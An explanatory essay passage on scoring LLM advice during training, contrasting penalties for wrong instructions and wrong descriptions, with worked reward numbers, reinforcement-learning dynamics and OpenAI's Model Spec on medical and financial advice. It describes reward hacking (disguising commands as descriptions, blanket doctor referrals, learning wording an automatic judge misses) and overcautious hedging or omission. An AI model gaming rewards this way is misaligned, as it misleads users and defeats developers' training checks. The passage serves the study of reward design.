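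The extra penalty makes sense only if a wrong instruction does more harm than a wrong description, so the objection is harder to answer if readers treat the two alike. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it followed from a risk estimate already available to them. There is no equally good evidence for chatbots.

Suppose people act on instructions and descriptions equally often and catch the same share of mistakes in each, but find correct instructions quicker to use. The right value of λ would then be 0. Setting it to 1 would make the model describe when it is 65% sure, which would give people an average benefit of 0.04 instead of the 0.30 they would get from instructions.

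### Rewording commands as descriptions

A model might also avoid the extra penalty without becoming more careful. Instead of "Take 400 mg," it could write "People with back pain usually take 400 mg." If the scoring program treats this as a description, the model risks losing one point instead of 1 + λ, and the patient may take the tablets anyway.

A larger penalty increases the incentive to disguise instructions as descriptions. If the model is 80% sure and λ is 3.6, an open instruction earns −0.12, while a disguised instruction and an honest description both earn 0.28, so the reward doesn't favor the honest description over the disguised instruction.

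Developers could reduce the problem by having a person or another model judge whether the answer picks out one action for the person who asked. Courts and regulators already consider this rather than relying on grammar alone. However, a model trained long enough against an automatic judge may learn wording that the judge misses.

Another option is to test how readers respond. A developer could show an answer to a group of people and ask what they would do next. If nearly all of them name the same action, the answer would count as an instruction, whatever its wording. Asking people about every training answer would cost too much, but a sample could show whether descriptions have started to work as instructions.

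A developer could also apply the extra penalty to any wrong answer to a question such as "How much should I take?" The model then couldn't avoid the penalty by rewording a directive, but giving an honest description instead wouldn't help either. It would have to choose between answering and staying silent, so the rule would no longer encourage the honest descriptions it was meant to reward.

### Hedging and omission

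The most practical objection is that penalising wrong instructions may produce a model that rarely gives instructions. On the medical benchmark NOHARM, most of the severe errors were already omissions. The reward rule doesn't penalise omissions, because giving no answer always earns 0.

A model could also exploit a separate score for directives by telling everyone to see a doctor. That instruction is rarely wrong, so the model would score close to 1 every time. Training should reward a referral only when the person needs one, and otherwise score it as if the model had not answered.

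A developer could deduct half a point when the model stays silent but the user needed help. With λ = 1, an instruction would still have to be more than 71% likely to be right to beat a description, but a description would beat silence at any confidence above 31%, down from 62.5%. The model would answer more often, and more of its answers would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn about this incentive to guess, so the penalty for silence has to be smaller when the model has little information.

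The reward for a description should also depend on how much the reader loses by having to work out what to do. If someone smells gas, "The smell may be a gas leak" is much less useful than "Leave the house." If a correct description in an emergency received a reward of only 0.1, then with λ = 1, instructing would have a higher expected reward than describing whenever the model was more than 53% confident.

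#### Getting stuck on the safer answer

Even if instructions earn higher rewards than descriptions, training may not teach the model to give them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers become more common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the paper's simplest case, the push towards an answer depends on how often the model already gives it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the model's current average.

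Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and λ is 1. Instructions then earn 0.85 on average and descriptions 0.52. The model starts out very cautious, giving descriptions 90% of the time, no answer 9% and instructions 1%, so its average reward is about 0.48.

Descriptions get a reward only about 0.04 above the average, but the model gives them 90% of the time, so the push towards them is 0.9 × 0.04, or about 0.04. Instructions get a reward 0.37 above the average, but the model gives them only 1% of the time, so the push towards them is 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.004. Training therefore pushes about ten times as hard towards descriptions, although instructions get a higher reward.

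Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a single prompt, a mediocre answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also found that rewarding partly correct answers can backfire when a model is noticeably more likely to give those than fully correct ones. This is a reason to be careful with the 0.6 reward for descriptions. A developer could first use sample answers to teach the model to give instructions more often, or lower the reward for descriptions where an instruction is clearly needed.

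Even a large penalty will do little to prevent a disastrous error that ordinary training seldom produces, such as recommending a tenfold overdose once in 100,000 answers. Developers would have to look for prompts that make such errors more likely and train on those.

### Weighting errors by expected harm

Training could penalise every error according to its expected harm, without a separate penalty for wrong directives. Expected harm already includes how likely people are to act on an error and how likely they are to catch it. Wrong directives would therefore get a larger penalty if people act on them more often, and the same penalty as errors that only misinform if the wording makes no difference.

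The table works out these rewards for the earlier invented example, in which acting on wrong advice lost either 100 or 10 units.

| Result | Average effect if a mistake costs 100 | Average effect if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Correct description | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Wrong description | −18 | −1.8 |
| Wrong instruction | −56 | −5.6 |
| Instructing is best above | 96% | 70% |

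No single threshold suits both columns. A model trained with λ = 3.6 gives an instruction only when it is more than 90% sure. When the harm from a mistake is 100, it would give instructions at 91% confidence that do more harm than good, and when the harm is 10, it would withhold instructions at 80% confidence that are worth giving.

A fixed penalty also treats very different instructions alike. Wrongly telling someone to go to the emergency room may waste their evening, while wrongly telling them not to go may lead to their death, but the reward rule subtracts 1 + λ for either error. Weighting the penalty by harm would make the model more willing to recommend precautions that do little harm if unnecessary, and less willing to advise against them.

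The harm from an error is difficult to estimate. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. Grading is also unreliable because graders often disagree about how severe an error is.

A developer could combine the two approaches by sorting questions into a few levels of risk. The extra penalty might be 0 for choosing a film, 1 for returning a faulty kettle, and 3.6 or more for medicines and court deadlines. Graders would only have to judge the rough level, and they could move a precaution that does little harm if unnecessary, such as "Go to the emergency room", to a lower level. This is less exact than weighting by harm, but nobody would need to know how many readers will follow each answer.

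### What a preference model rewards

When developers train a reward model on people's choices, they don't set λ directly. The model's scores reflect what people preferred, so researchers have to test which answers it scores highly. In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users often approved of answers that risked distorting their judgment. They also tested a reward model trained on people's choices. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

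Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations ending in a request that invited a disempowering reply, such as a user asking what to do. A smaller model, told to be disempowering, then answered each one ten times. They kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced disempowering replies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 classified them. When a user asked the model to make a moral decision for them, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but refusing, asking for consent or referring the user back to their own values did not.

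To see what the reward model encouraged, the researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, taking several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies imitates stronger training. For comparison, they used two artificial scorers, one that always chose disempowering replies and one that always avoided them.

The real reward model neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much. It sometimes chose one when a better reply was available, but it didn't strongly favour them, even though users' ratings might have suggested it would. Training on its scores would therefore do little to correct the problem.

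This doesn't test wrong instructions, because a direct answer to a moral question can be disempowering even if it is good advice, and a wrong ibuprofen dose might not be disempowering. The conversations were also invented and deliberately difficult. But the method would work for directive errors. A researcher could collect pairs of answers with the same factual mistake, one phrased as an instruction and the other as a description, and check which scores higher.

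Developers should be wary of judging a reward model only by how often it ranks two answers correctly. Shang and colleagues point out that this measure treats all ranking mistakes as equally harmful. They developed alternatives that account for how much each mistake would affect training. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better, although the relationship was sometimes weak.

### OpenAI's rules on advice

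Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and often use them to generate training examples. Rules about advice in these documents can therefore affect what a model learns, even if they contain no numbers.

The company's usage policies, by contrast, are addressed to users. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that they prohibit using the company's services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. After an update on October 29, 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT had stopped answering medical and legal questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed and that earlier versions of the policies had contained a similar warning. The law firm Baker Donelson also concluded that people could still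 ask for advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model answering legal, medical or financial questions was to "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give. It was also to add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. Companies building their own products on OpenAI's models could override this default.

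The examples don't separate acceptable from unacceptable answers by whether they instruct or describe. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, the unacceptable answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension," which is a description. The approved answer explains several possible causes and adds that standing up slowly may prevent the symptoms, a statement phrased as a fact that effectively tells the user what to do.

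The example about buying shares in a fictional company called Acme shows the rewording problem more clearly. In the approved answer, the assistant says it can't give direct financial advice, then adds that index funds serve most people's goals better than individual shares. A user could easily read this as a recommendation not to buy Acme. But the Spec also rejects an answer that only declines to help, so it doesn't treat refusal as automatically safe.

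It treats missing information similarly. If a user sends a blurred photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medicine. Saying "I can't answer that" and guessing that the pill is ibuprofen both break the rule.

The same document ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking resembles the reward rule, but it concerns how sure the model sounds, not whether it tells someone to act. A confident "400 mg is safe for you" and a confident "Take 400 mg" would rank equally low if wrong.

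A ranking also doesn't determine how cautious the model should be. Rewards of 1, 0.9, 0, −1 and −1.1 would fit the order, and so would 1, 0.1, 0, −1 and −10. A confident answer is better than a hedged one under the first set when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, but under the second only when it is more than 91% likely. Under the Spec, the model should express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm, which suggests different thresholds for different risks.

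This version dates from October 27, 2025. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains OpenAI's update of October 29, 2026. The updated Spec is organised around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and follow relevant professional norms.

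These values can conflict when a patient asks for a dose. An explanation helps her choose for herself, but a clear warning not to take ibuprofen may do more to prevent harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the updated Spec similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For advice, a more useful example would be one where the model is 80% sure of the right dose for a patient.
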